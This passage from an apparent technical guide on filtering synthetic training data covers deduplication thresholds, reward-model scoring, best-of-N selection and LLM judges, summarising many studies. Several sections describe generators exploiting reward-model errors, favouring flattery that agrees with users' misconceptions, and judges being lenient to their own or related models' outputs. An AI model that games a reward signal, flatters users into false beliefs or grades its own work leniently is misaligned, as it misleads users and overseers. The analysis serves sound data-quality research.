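It hardly matters which of several exact copies is kept, and the code usually keeps the first. Near-copies can differ in quality, but keeping the best one means scoring them all, so the scoring layer has to run before deduplication. Preferring a response whose final answer a checker has confirmed takes less compute.

*AQL-Lite* (2026), on training a model further on Arabic text, describes merging similar pairs into clusters and keeping one document from each. If A resembles B and B resembles C, a cluster can contain all three even though A and C are quite different. With a cosine threshold of 0.92, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.92² − 1, or about 0.69. That is slightly below the typical similarity between two different ideas in the metaphor study, though the two studies may use different encoders.

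A safer procedure goes through the responses from best to worst and keeps each one unless it is too similar to one already kept. Every removed response then has a similar one in the final set.

### Where to set the threshold

Published thresholds are a starting point, but they apply to a particular measure and a particular kind of text.

| Source | Texts compared | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
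| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Fields chosen by task type | Jaccard, character 3-grams | 0.85 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Fields chosen by task type | Cosine | 0.92 |
| Guo and colleagues | Instructions | Cosine | 0.9 |
| *Fine-T2I* | Prompts for image generators | Cosine | 0.8 |
| *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | User prompts | Jaccard, word 3-grams | 0.9 |

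The 0.9 threshold for instructions and the 0.8 threshold for image prompts use the same encoder, so the encoder alone does not determine which threshold to use.

The similarity among human-written instructions can help set a threshold for finding near-copies. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, generated 78,000 Russian instructions and compared those for the same type of task. They removed instructions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, then did the same with chrF, which measures overlap in character n-grams. Next, they calculated the 95th percentile of similarity among expert-written instructions for each task type. An LLM judge decided whether the remaining generated instructions above that level were duplicates. This procedure and a language filter left 26,000 instructions.

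Martynov and colleagues report that diversity increased significantly, but in their table the mean cosine distance between instructions falls from 0.380 to 0.349, which would mean that the remaining instructions are closer together. The mean is a poor test of deduplication anyway, because even if every remaining instruction had started with two copies, duplicates would have made up less than 0.01 percent of all pairs. Reading a sample of pairs just above and just below the threshold is more informative. It shows whether the filter finds duplicates, but not whether removing them helps training. The OpenThoughts developers tested that for fuzzy deduplication by training models on the resulting data.

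### Nearly identical words, opposite conclusions

Consider two answers to a question about medicines:

- The two medicines are safe to take together at the usual dose, so you can start the new one tonight.
- The two medicines are not safe to take together at the usual dose, so you cannot start the new one tonight.

They share 17 of 20 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.85. If both also contained the same 100 other words, the similarity would rise to 117/120, or 0.98. Deduplication would keep only one of them, and a rule that keeps the first copy could well keep the dangerous one. Removing either would also destroy a useful preference pair, since the two responses differ only in the point that matters.

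Embeddings have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A threshold low enough to flag the harmless rewording as a duplicate would therefore flag the negation too.

Embeddings do respond to negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces much of the problem to the size of the edit, since a reversal often changes one word and a restatement changes many. In an unmatched comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases. When the two kinds of edit were matched, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. But a real pool contains unmatched edits, so a fixed threshold will still make this error.

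Training the encoder further helps. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that training on generated contrasting examples significantly improved results on negation benchmarks. A simpler safeguard is to extract the final answer, numbers and negating words from both responses in a candidate pair, and to keep both if these differ. An LLM judge could also compare the two responses, but it has to see the most similar pairs as well as the borderline ones. Martynov and colleagues' procedure removes anything with a similarity above 0.8 before the judge reads it.

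### Phrases that recur across the pool

Hundreds of responses can open with the same stock phrase even when no two are near-copies. To catch such phrases, Banerjee and colleagues counted 5-grams across their whole generated dataset. They treated any 5-gram that occurred in more than 5 percent of documents as boilerplate and discarded every document that contained it. They also discarded any document that repeated a 5-gram more than twice.

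This filter is harsher than the other methods because it doesn't keep even one of the matching answers. If 6 percent of answers contain "talk to your doctor about", it removes all of those answers, even if they are otherwise varied. The result also depends on the mix of tasks, since a phrase that is common in medical answers may appear in less than 5 percent of the whole dataset once the developer adds enough programming questions.

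The paper's examples show that the filter's decisions can be hard to interpret. The conversation it kept and the one it dropped both begin with "I've been thinking a lot about" and contain "What are your thoughts on". Since the filter kept a conversation with both phrases, neither can have been common enough to count as boilerplate under the stated rule. Something else in the dropped conversation probably triggered the filter, perhaps the assistant's "I'd be happy to help with that!"

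The filter removed many helpfulness conversations and few summarisation examples, but Banerjee and colleagues give no separate count for it. They say that all the cleaning steps together, including filtering by length, removed roughly half of the raw candidates across both tasks. Their detailed counts match this only for helpfulness, where 105,882 of 214,528 conversations survived, a loss of 51 percent. For summarisation, 110,448 of 154,432 examples survived, a loss of 28 percent.

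## Scoring responses with a reward model

Responses B and E in the winter example both explain the seasons correctly, but E is badly written. No simple rule measures how well a text is written, yet people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from many such choices to score a single response.

### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

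p = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. If response B scores 2.0 and response E scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that a person prefers B is 82 percent.

Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. Training repeats these steps:

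1. Run the model on the prompt followed by the preferred response. The added layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score, r(x, y_c).
2. Do the same for the rejected response to get r(x, y_r).
3. Compute the loss, −log sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator preferred B and 1.70 if the annotator preferred E.

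*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers usually train a reward model for only one pass over the preference data, because further passes lead to overfitting. Overfitting is also a risk when annotators rank many responses to one prompt, because the resulting pairs are closely related. Nine responses produce 36 pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI averaged the pairs from each prompt into a single update so that no prompt dominated.

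The basic formula doesn't account for how strongly an annotator preferred one response over the other. Meta added a margin for this when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

### Why scoring is cheap

A reward model needs one forward pass, or one run of the network over its input, to score a response. Because the text already exists, the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Generating text is slower because each new token depends on the previous ones and needs its own pass. An LLM judge that writes a 200-token explanation has to read the response and then run about 200 more passes, one after another.

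When a batch contains responses of different lengths, the software pads the shorter ones, which wastes some computation. Sorting the responses by length before batching removes most of this waste.

The drawback is that the score is a single number with no explanation. If response E scores 0.5, the developer can't tell from that number whether its grammar or its content lowered the score.

### Best-of-N, top share and fixed threshold

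Once every response has a score, the developer can use best-of-N selection, a top-share rule or a fixed threshold. A top-share rule keeps the highest-scoring share of the whole pool, such as the best quarter. A fixed threshold keeps every response that scores above a set value.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares best-of-N with a top-share rule on five prompts with four responses each. The table uses the same scores and adds a threshold of 0.75.

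| Prompt | Scores | Best-of-4 | Top quarter of pool | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – |

Best-of-4 and top-quarter selection both keep five responses, but top-quarter selection keeps two for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. The threshold keeps only three. The same threshold would keep more from a better generator, whose responses would score higher.

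Best-of-N therefore suits cases where every prompt must stay in the training set. The book reports that successful projects have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and that using too few makes training biased or noisy. The responses must also differ enough for the choice between them to matter, so developers commonly set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, between 0.7 and 1.0.

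### Scores from different prompts

The top-share and threshold rules compare scores across prompts, but training never does, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. Suppose a second reward model adds a constant c(x) to every score, with a different constant for each prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

In the loss, the constant cancels:

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) − r(x, y_r) − c(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

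The two models have exactly the same loss on any set of preference pairs, so the training data gives no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose these two models score the same six responses:

| Prompt | Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: prove that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3 | Complete proof | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| | Right idea with a gap | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| | Wrong proof | −1.2 | 0.3 |
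| Easy: suggest a name for a grey cat | Apt name with a reason | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| | "Cat" | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| | List of dog breeds | 1.3 | −0.7 |

With Model 1, a threshold of 1.0 drops every answer to the hard prompt, including the complete proof, but keeps the list of dog breeds. Model 2 scores each answer to the hard prompt 1.5 higher than Model 1 does, and each answer to the easy prompt 2.0 lower. With Model 2, the same threshold keeps the complete proof, the proof with a gap and the apt name. Best-of-N picks the complete proof and the apt name with either model.

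A single network produces all of a reward model's scores, so the constant offset in each prompt's scores is not arbitrary, and scores may be partly comparable across prompts. But the developer has to check whether they are, because low loss on preference pairs does not show it.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) filtered generated instructions by having a model write several responses to each one, scoring the responses with a reward model, and using the lowest score to represent the instruction. A single threshold changed the mix of topics, because scores ran higher in some categories than in others. The researchers therefore generated 32 instructions from each pair of example instructions and kept the one with the highest score. Both examples came from the same category, so most comparisons stayed within a topic. A single threshold would cause the same problem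 when filtering responses.

Another remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score before comparing responses, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) does. This removes c(x), but also any information about whether the responses to a prompt are good or bad as a group, so the best of several poor answers gets a high centred score.

### Marking responses as acceptable

Preference pairs don't record whether either response was good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the data to include this. Their annotator sees the responses and can also reject them all, which they call the outside option. For two responses with scores R₁ and R₂, the probability of choosing the first is

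e^(R₁) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, whose score is fixed at 0. If R₁ is 1 and R₂ is −1, the annotator rejects both responses 24 percent of the time. Adding 2 to both scores lowers this to 4 percent. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt now changes the loss, so the data determines where zero lies. A response with a positive score is more likely than not to beat the outside option, so the developer can use zero as the threshold for every prompt.

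The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid. Its developers used the label only to remove those pairs, so their reward model was not trained on it.

Rho and Lee tested their method on one small task, in which a model with 270 million parameters had to continue the openings of negative IMDB film reviews and make them positive. A sentiment classifier measured the true quality, and positive text counted as acceptable. The researchers added random noise to simulate human choices and trained the reward model on 10,000 of them. With best-of-32 sampling, the system accepted the highest-scoring response if its score was above zero. Its precision was 88.0 percent and its recall was 95.4 percent.

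They then raised the threshold as the number of samples grew, from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. This version drew two batches of 16 and stopped after the first if it contained a response above the threshold. Precision rose to 94.3 percent, but recall fell to 65.7 percent, meaning the filter rejected about a third of the acceptable responses. Real annotators disagree in less regular ways than simulated ones, and acceptability is harder to define for most tasks than for film-review sentiment.

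### Why a larger N selects more errors

Generating more responses gives a reward model more good answers to choose from, but also more chances to overrate a response. A score can be thought of as true quality plus an error, and the response with the highest score tends to have both high quality and an error in its favour. As the number of responses grows, the highest score and its expected error both increase.

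Suppose that a response's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of N responses has an average error of 0.73 at N = 4, 1.25 at N = 16 and 1.66 at N = 64. Its average quality rises by the same amounts, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

Generating more responses per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one can lower quality if the reward model scores a rare fault very highly. Suppose one response in 100 has a fault that always puts it at the top of the ranking. The response kept will be faulty 4 percent of the time when chosen from 4 responses, and 47 percent of the time when chosen from 64 (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

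In the IMDB test, Rho and Lee counted false acceptances, which are unacceptable responses that were selected and scored above zero. These rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, but average quality also rose, so more samples helped overall. They argue mathematically that the danger is greatest for hard prompts, where the generator almost never produces an acceptable answer and extra samples mostly add bad answers that the reward model might overrate.

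Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to correct the overrated responses. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. Generate N responses to a prompt and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from a fixed reference model.
3. Keep the loss on the original preference pairs low, so that the reward model doesn't become too pessimistic about good responses.

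They then used the new model for best-of-N selection. The table gives the percentage of selected responses that an LLM judge preferred to a human-written one.

| Reward model | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |

The paper's caption labels these results as IMDB, but its text describes them as results on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and the figures for N = 64 match the summarisation results elsewhere in the paper. The only best-of-N figure for IMDB is for the ordinary reward model, whose chosen responses had a 90.7 percent likelihood of being positive, against 89.6 percent without selection. The pessimistic model's 98.3 percent on IMDB comes from reinforcement learning.

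The pessimistic model did better on summarisation at every N, but the results don't show that a larger N is harmful, because the ordinary model's win rate rose from 28.4 to 34.2 percent as N increased. By N = 128 the gap was only 2.6 points, about as much as the pessimistic model's win rate moved from one N to the next. The experiment also covered only one task, one judge, and generators and reward models of about one billion parameters.

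Reinforcement learning exposed the ordinary model's errors much more clearly. The ordinary model gave a win rate of 40.2 percent with the usual penalty for moving away from the original generator, but only 7.2 percent without it. The pessimistic model gave 40.8 percent without the penalty. Best-of-N can only choose among responses the original generator would write, which limits how far it can exploit a reward model's errors. Repeated rounds of selection and fine-tuning loosen this limit because each round changes the generator.

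### Length, lists, flattery and vagueness

Over-selection matters most when a reward model makes the same error repeatedly, because selection then pushes the whole dataset in one direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models for five such biases. The models ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same preference dataset.

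For each bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to 100 questions to add the feature, for example by making the text longer. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to take the feature out again. The test compared the two rewrites with each other, because comparing a rewrite with the original would also measure any other changes that rewriting makes. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. This is how often the reward models and the people favoured the version with more of the feature:

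| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Slightly below people | About 50% |

The reward models and people both heavily favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 13 percent of those pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half. The reward models favoured flattering responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6 percent of the individual pairs, so similar overall rates don't show that models and people prefer the same responses.

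These figures are rough because each bias has only 100 pairs and annotators often disagreed. The three people who judged vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

The training data is part of the cause. When only one response in a training pair used a list, that response was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to show more of a bias. The reward models' disagreement with people then fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, which could be chance. It rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery, which the original models had not favoured more than people did.

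Corrections for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a short correct answer (171 words on average) and with a wordier version of it (477 words). An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did so less often when it was wordy. Selecting responses with such a model could favour short wrong answers over long correct ones.

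All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. They scored the confident version higher even when the answer was wrong. A dataset filtered with these models would teach the generator to sound certain even when it should express doubt.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some biases without retraining. To correct for length, they averaged the reward model's internal states for wordy correct answers, did the same for short ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. Before computing a score from the internal state h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

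h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This reduced the biases for length, doubt and answer position without a significant loss of general accuracy. It didn't work well for flattery or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. These two biases seem to depend on more than one direction.

Flattery is most harmful when the user is wrong. For each of many prompts, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with a user's misconception and 64 that corrected it. On a significant share of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a different test, in which the flattering rewrites mostly changed the tone. A reward model could match people's preference for a friendly tone and still reward agreement with a false claim.

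*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that a generator trained to exploit either length or flattery also produces more of the other, and argues that correcting one bias may push the generator toward exploiting another. Some preference for length is legitimate because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Yu and colleagues applied a mild correction when choosing preference pairs, combining the reward score with a length penalty so that the shorter response won when the scores were close.

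### How accurate current reward models are

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of comparisons in which it gives the better response a higher score. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time with two responses and 25 percent with four. RewardBench 2, a common benchmark, has 1,865 samples and mostly uses groups of four, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties.

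A reward model that usually ranks pairs correctly can still often miss the best of several responses, because it has to rank that response above every alternative. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on both pairs and sets of four. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each one. A question about armed robbery, for example, might ask for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to give teenagers at a workshop. The highest accuracy was 69.97 percent on pairs and 49.27 percent when choosing among all four. Models that were more accurate on pairs also tended to be better at choosing among four.

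Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open model, had the highest accuracy on pairs, at about 73 percent on chat and safety and 66 percent on reasoning. If its errors on the three comparisons within a group were independent, it would pick the best of four responses 34 percent of the time (0.7³). It picked the best response 49 percent of the time, probably because its errors tend to fall in the same groups.

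Zhou and Li made their test difficult by using four responses that are all meant to be competent and differ only in how well they fit the prompt. A reward model would probably do better on a pool that contains plainly bad answers. Language models also decided which response fit each prompt, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks. Still, the test resembles a real pool after earlier layers have removed the broken responses, leaving only plausible ones.

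Accuracy is also limited when the better response depends on who is asking. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76 percent accuracy in any of three subject areas. Standard reward models scored from 48.5 to 74.95 percent, and larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model scored below the 7-billion-parameter version from the same family in all three areas.

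## Grading responses with an LLM judge

A developer can tell an LLM judge, but not a reward model, to check the astronomy in response D, which attributes winter to the Earth's distance from the Sun.

### How a judge differs from a reward model

A reward model learns its standards from preference pairs, so changing those standards means collecting new pairs and training again. A judge follows written criteria, which a developer can rewrite in minutes. The developer can also include a source text or reference answer in the prompt and ask for a reason with each verdict. These reasons help the developer find badly worded criteria, although a stated reason may not be what determined the verdict.

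A judge costs more because it must read the instructions as well as the response, then write a verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with list prices from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens. At those prices, grading a million responses with 1,500 input tokens per call would cost between $225 and $7,500, plus the cost of the judge's output. Some pipelines therefore send only uncertain cases to a judge.

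### Choosing the format

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three formats for LLM judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses. In direct assessment, it scores one response on a scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no to each of several criteria.

Pairwise comparison produces preference pairs directly, but the winner may still be a bad response. Comparing eight responses with one another also takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Direct assessment, which scores each response on its own, takes eight calls and allows a fixed threshold, but a judge may give nearly every response the same score, such as 4. Scoring each criterion separately shows what is wrong with a response and lets the developer decide which faults matter most.

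A judge without a source or reference relies on its own knowledge, so it may accept an error that it would make itself. With a source text, it can check whether the source supports each claim, but it may reject true statements that the source doesn't contain. Judges find different faults with and without a source, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with their pair of filters. A reference answer helps when a question has one correct explanation, though an incorrect reference will mislead the judge.

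Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 20 percent of responses independently, their majority vote errs on about 10 percent, but if they always err on the same responses, the vote still errs on 20 percent. Requiring all three to approve a response raises precision but lowers recall. Three independent judges that each accept 90 percent of good responses would all accept only 73 percent of them (0.9³).

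### A short rubric

This rubric is for the winter question. The judge also receives a reference answer, which says that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. The table shows the rubric applied to the false response D and the badly written response E.

| Criterion | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The response names the same cause as the reference. | No: it names distance | Yes |
| 2. It explains how the cause it names would make winter colder. | Yes | Yes |
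| 3. It has two or three sentences. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A reader could follow it at the first reading. | Yes | No: the second sentence rambles |

Both responses meet three of the four criteria, so a pass mark of three would keep the false answer along with the clumsy one. The developer can avoid this by making the first criterion compulsory. If the second criterion were worded "explains why winter is colder", judges would disagree about whether D meets it. Code could check the third criterion with less compute.

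### A small judge for a billion pairs

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. The answers consist mostly of excerpts from the documents. The researchers filtered the pairs with Flow Judge, a model with only 3.8 billion parameters, and kept those that scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant the answer was irrelevant, and a 5 meant it addressed the instruction without vague, repetitive or extraneous content. The filter also removed pairs with malformed instructions or with answers that the document didn't support.

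For each of two document collections, they then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on judged and unjudged data, using the same number of tokens for both.

| Test | 23 billion tokens: unjudged | 23 billion tokens: judged | 300 billion tokens: unjudged | 300 billion tokens: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval, accuracy | 30.1% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| MixEval-Hard, accuracy | 20.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
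| MT-Bench-101, score out of 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval, wins against the other version | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 61.4% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that judging improves performance overall, but their results are mixed. The clearest gain was in the direct comparison on the larger collection, but the same comparison on the smaller collection favoured the unjudged data. Scores on MixEval, which compares answers with a reference, barely changed on the larger collection.

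### A reviewer that sees only the statute

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated questions and answers from German statutes and had a reviewer based on GPT-4 check them. The reviewer saw the statute text and up to five question-and-answer pairs written from it, and gave each pair a yes or no with a one-sentence reason. A pair passed only if the statute could answer the question, the statute fully supported the answer, and the pair did not repeat another.

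| Level | Before | After | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: content of one provision | 12,048 | 9,993 | 83% |
| 2: a client's wording | 12,194 | 8,986 | 74% |
| 3: a realistic scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63% |
| 4: several provisions together | 441 | 441 | 100% |
| All | 31,777 | 23,905 | 75% |

Most rejected pairs were in levels 1 and 2, as Bashir and colleagues say, but level 3 lost the largest share of its pairs. Every level 4 pair passed, which deserves scrutiny because level 4 has the hardest questions and the published reviewer prompt has room for only a single clause.

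The prompt is also flawed because it requires the reviewer to evaluate each pair independently but reject any pair that closely resembles another. A reviewer who followed this literally would reject both copies, but the developer wants to keep one.

Fine-tuning on the filtered data raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 3 12B, from 36.8 to 76.4 percent on open questions about the German Civil Code. The comparison dataset raised it to only 46.6 percent, but that dataset had no reviewer and used a simpler generation prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed.

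### Order effects

A judge comparing two responses may choose one because of its position. The usual test is to swap the responses and see whether the verdict changes. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping reversed 24 to 53 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average swap error of 31 percent across eight judges on responses that contain advertising.

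*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher rate with four older open models, which reversed 55.4 percent of their verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half, so a higher rate points to a systematic preference for one position. These judges picked the first response 78 percent of the time.

Other judges favour the second response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's results on a set of summaries depended on the order in which the summaries were shown. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these cases, and the first in both orders in only one. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of general chat questions, Norman and colleagues found that the same model's choices were only 4 points from an even split. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the judge.

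The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the order in which two responses are presented to the judge matters most when they are close in quality. Such pairs are common once earlier layers have removed the broken responses.

The standard remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two responses in both orders and keep the preference pair only if the same response wins twice. This doubles the number of judge calls and discards pairs whose verdict flipped, even when one response is better. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't help, because a repeatable judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' tests, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it had the strongest position bias. Grading one response at a time avoids order effects.

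### Leniency towards its own outputs

A judge may also be too generous to responses that it wrote itself. Pombal and colleagues measured this with criteria that code can verify, such as a ban on commas. Twelve models answered the prompts and judged one another's responses. The researchers looked only at criteria that a response had failed, and calculated

leniency ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own responses / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' responses.

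A ratio of 1 means no special leniency. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On programming problems, where each unit test served as a criterion, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, at 97 percent, so the ratio probably compares two low error rates.

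Some apparent leniency is ordinary error, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for that answer too. In reproductions of four earlier studies, such errors accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results stopped being statistically significant.

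A generator that grades its own responses will pass many of its own mistakes, whether because it favours its own output or because the problems are too hard for it. Switching to another judge of similar ability would reduce the favouritism, but might do little about problems that are too hard for both models.

If the pool contains responses from several generators, a judge may favour those from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues compared how strongly different judges supported the same family's responses and found that support was 6.7 percentage points higher on average when the judge came from that family. Judges also gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this difference in predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent.

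Hiding the author's name is a simple precaution. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task that avoids differences in writing style and found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the author. Labelling an entry as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. However, a familiar style remains visible when the name is hidden. A majority vote of judges from five families also reduced, but did not eliminate, leniency in Pombal and colleagues' tests. Leniency was considerably worse in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats.

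### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use that name for inflated scores that arise because the model that generated the training data is related to the judge. They define three kinds of relatedness:

- **Same model:** one model both generates the data and judges the result.
- **Inheritance:** developers built one model from the other, by fine-tuning it or by training on its outputs.
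- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes from one model family, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might have included other models' outputs. The same three models that wrote the answers then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

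To measure the bias, let w(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The average win rate of student i under the two judges is

a(i) = (w(i, i) + w(i, j)) / 2,

and the preference leakage score is

½ · [(w(i, i) − a(i)) / a(i) + (w(j, j) − a(j)) / a(j)].

For example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1 percent of the wins over Gemini's student on AlpacaEval. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8 percent, and its own 63.2 percent. The averages are 45.95 percent for GPT-4o's student and 54.05 percent for Gemini's, so the score is

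½ · (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05) = 18.4 percent.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent with the Mistral students and 27.9 percent with the Qwen students. It was also high for Llama and Gemini, at 16.4 and 21.9 percent. But it was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, at −0.1 and 1.7 percent, so leakage doesn't occur with every pair of models. The score doesn't identify which judge in a pair is wrong. In a separate comparison with human labels on 100 questions, Gemini was the most biased judge and Llama the least.

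Li and colleagues then varied how closely the generators and judges were related, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
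| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance case, a student model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student. The bias was almost as large as when the judge wrote the data itself.

In another test, closer to filtering, each model chose the better of two existing responses, and student models trained on these preferences. The average leakage score was 5.2 percent, much lower than when the model wrote the answers. But a judge that selects training data may still favour the resulting model, so a developer should evaluate that model with a different judge, preferably from another model family.

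The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive features. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

Telling the judge to be impartial didn't help. On a set of human-labelled comparisons, a related measure of bias rose from 17.8 to 18.3 with that instruction, and fell only to 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Correcting the judge's scores using a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3. These experiments used models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

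A developer can check for leakage by adding a control judge that is unrelated to any of the generators. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a check that flags a judge only if it favours the related student more than the control does, by a margin too large to be chance.

### Checking a judge against human labels

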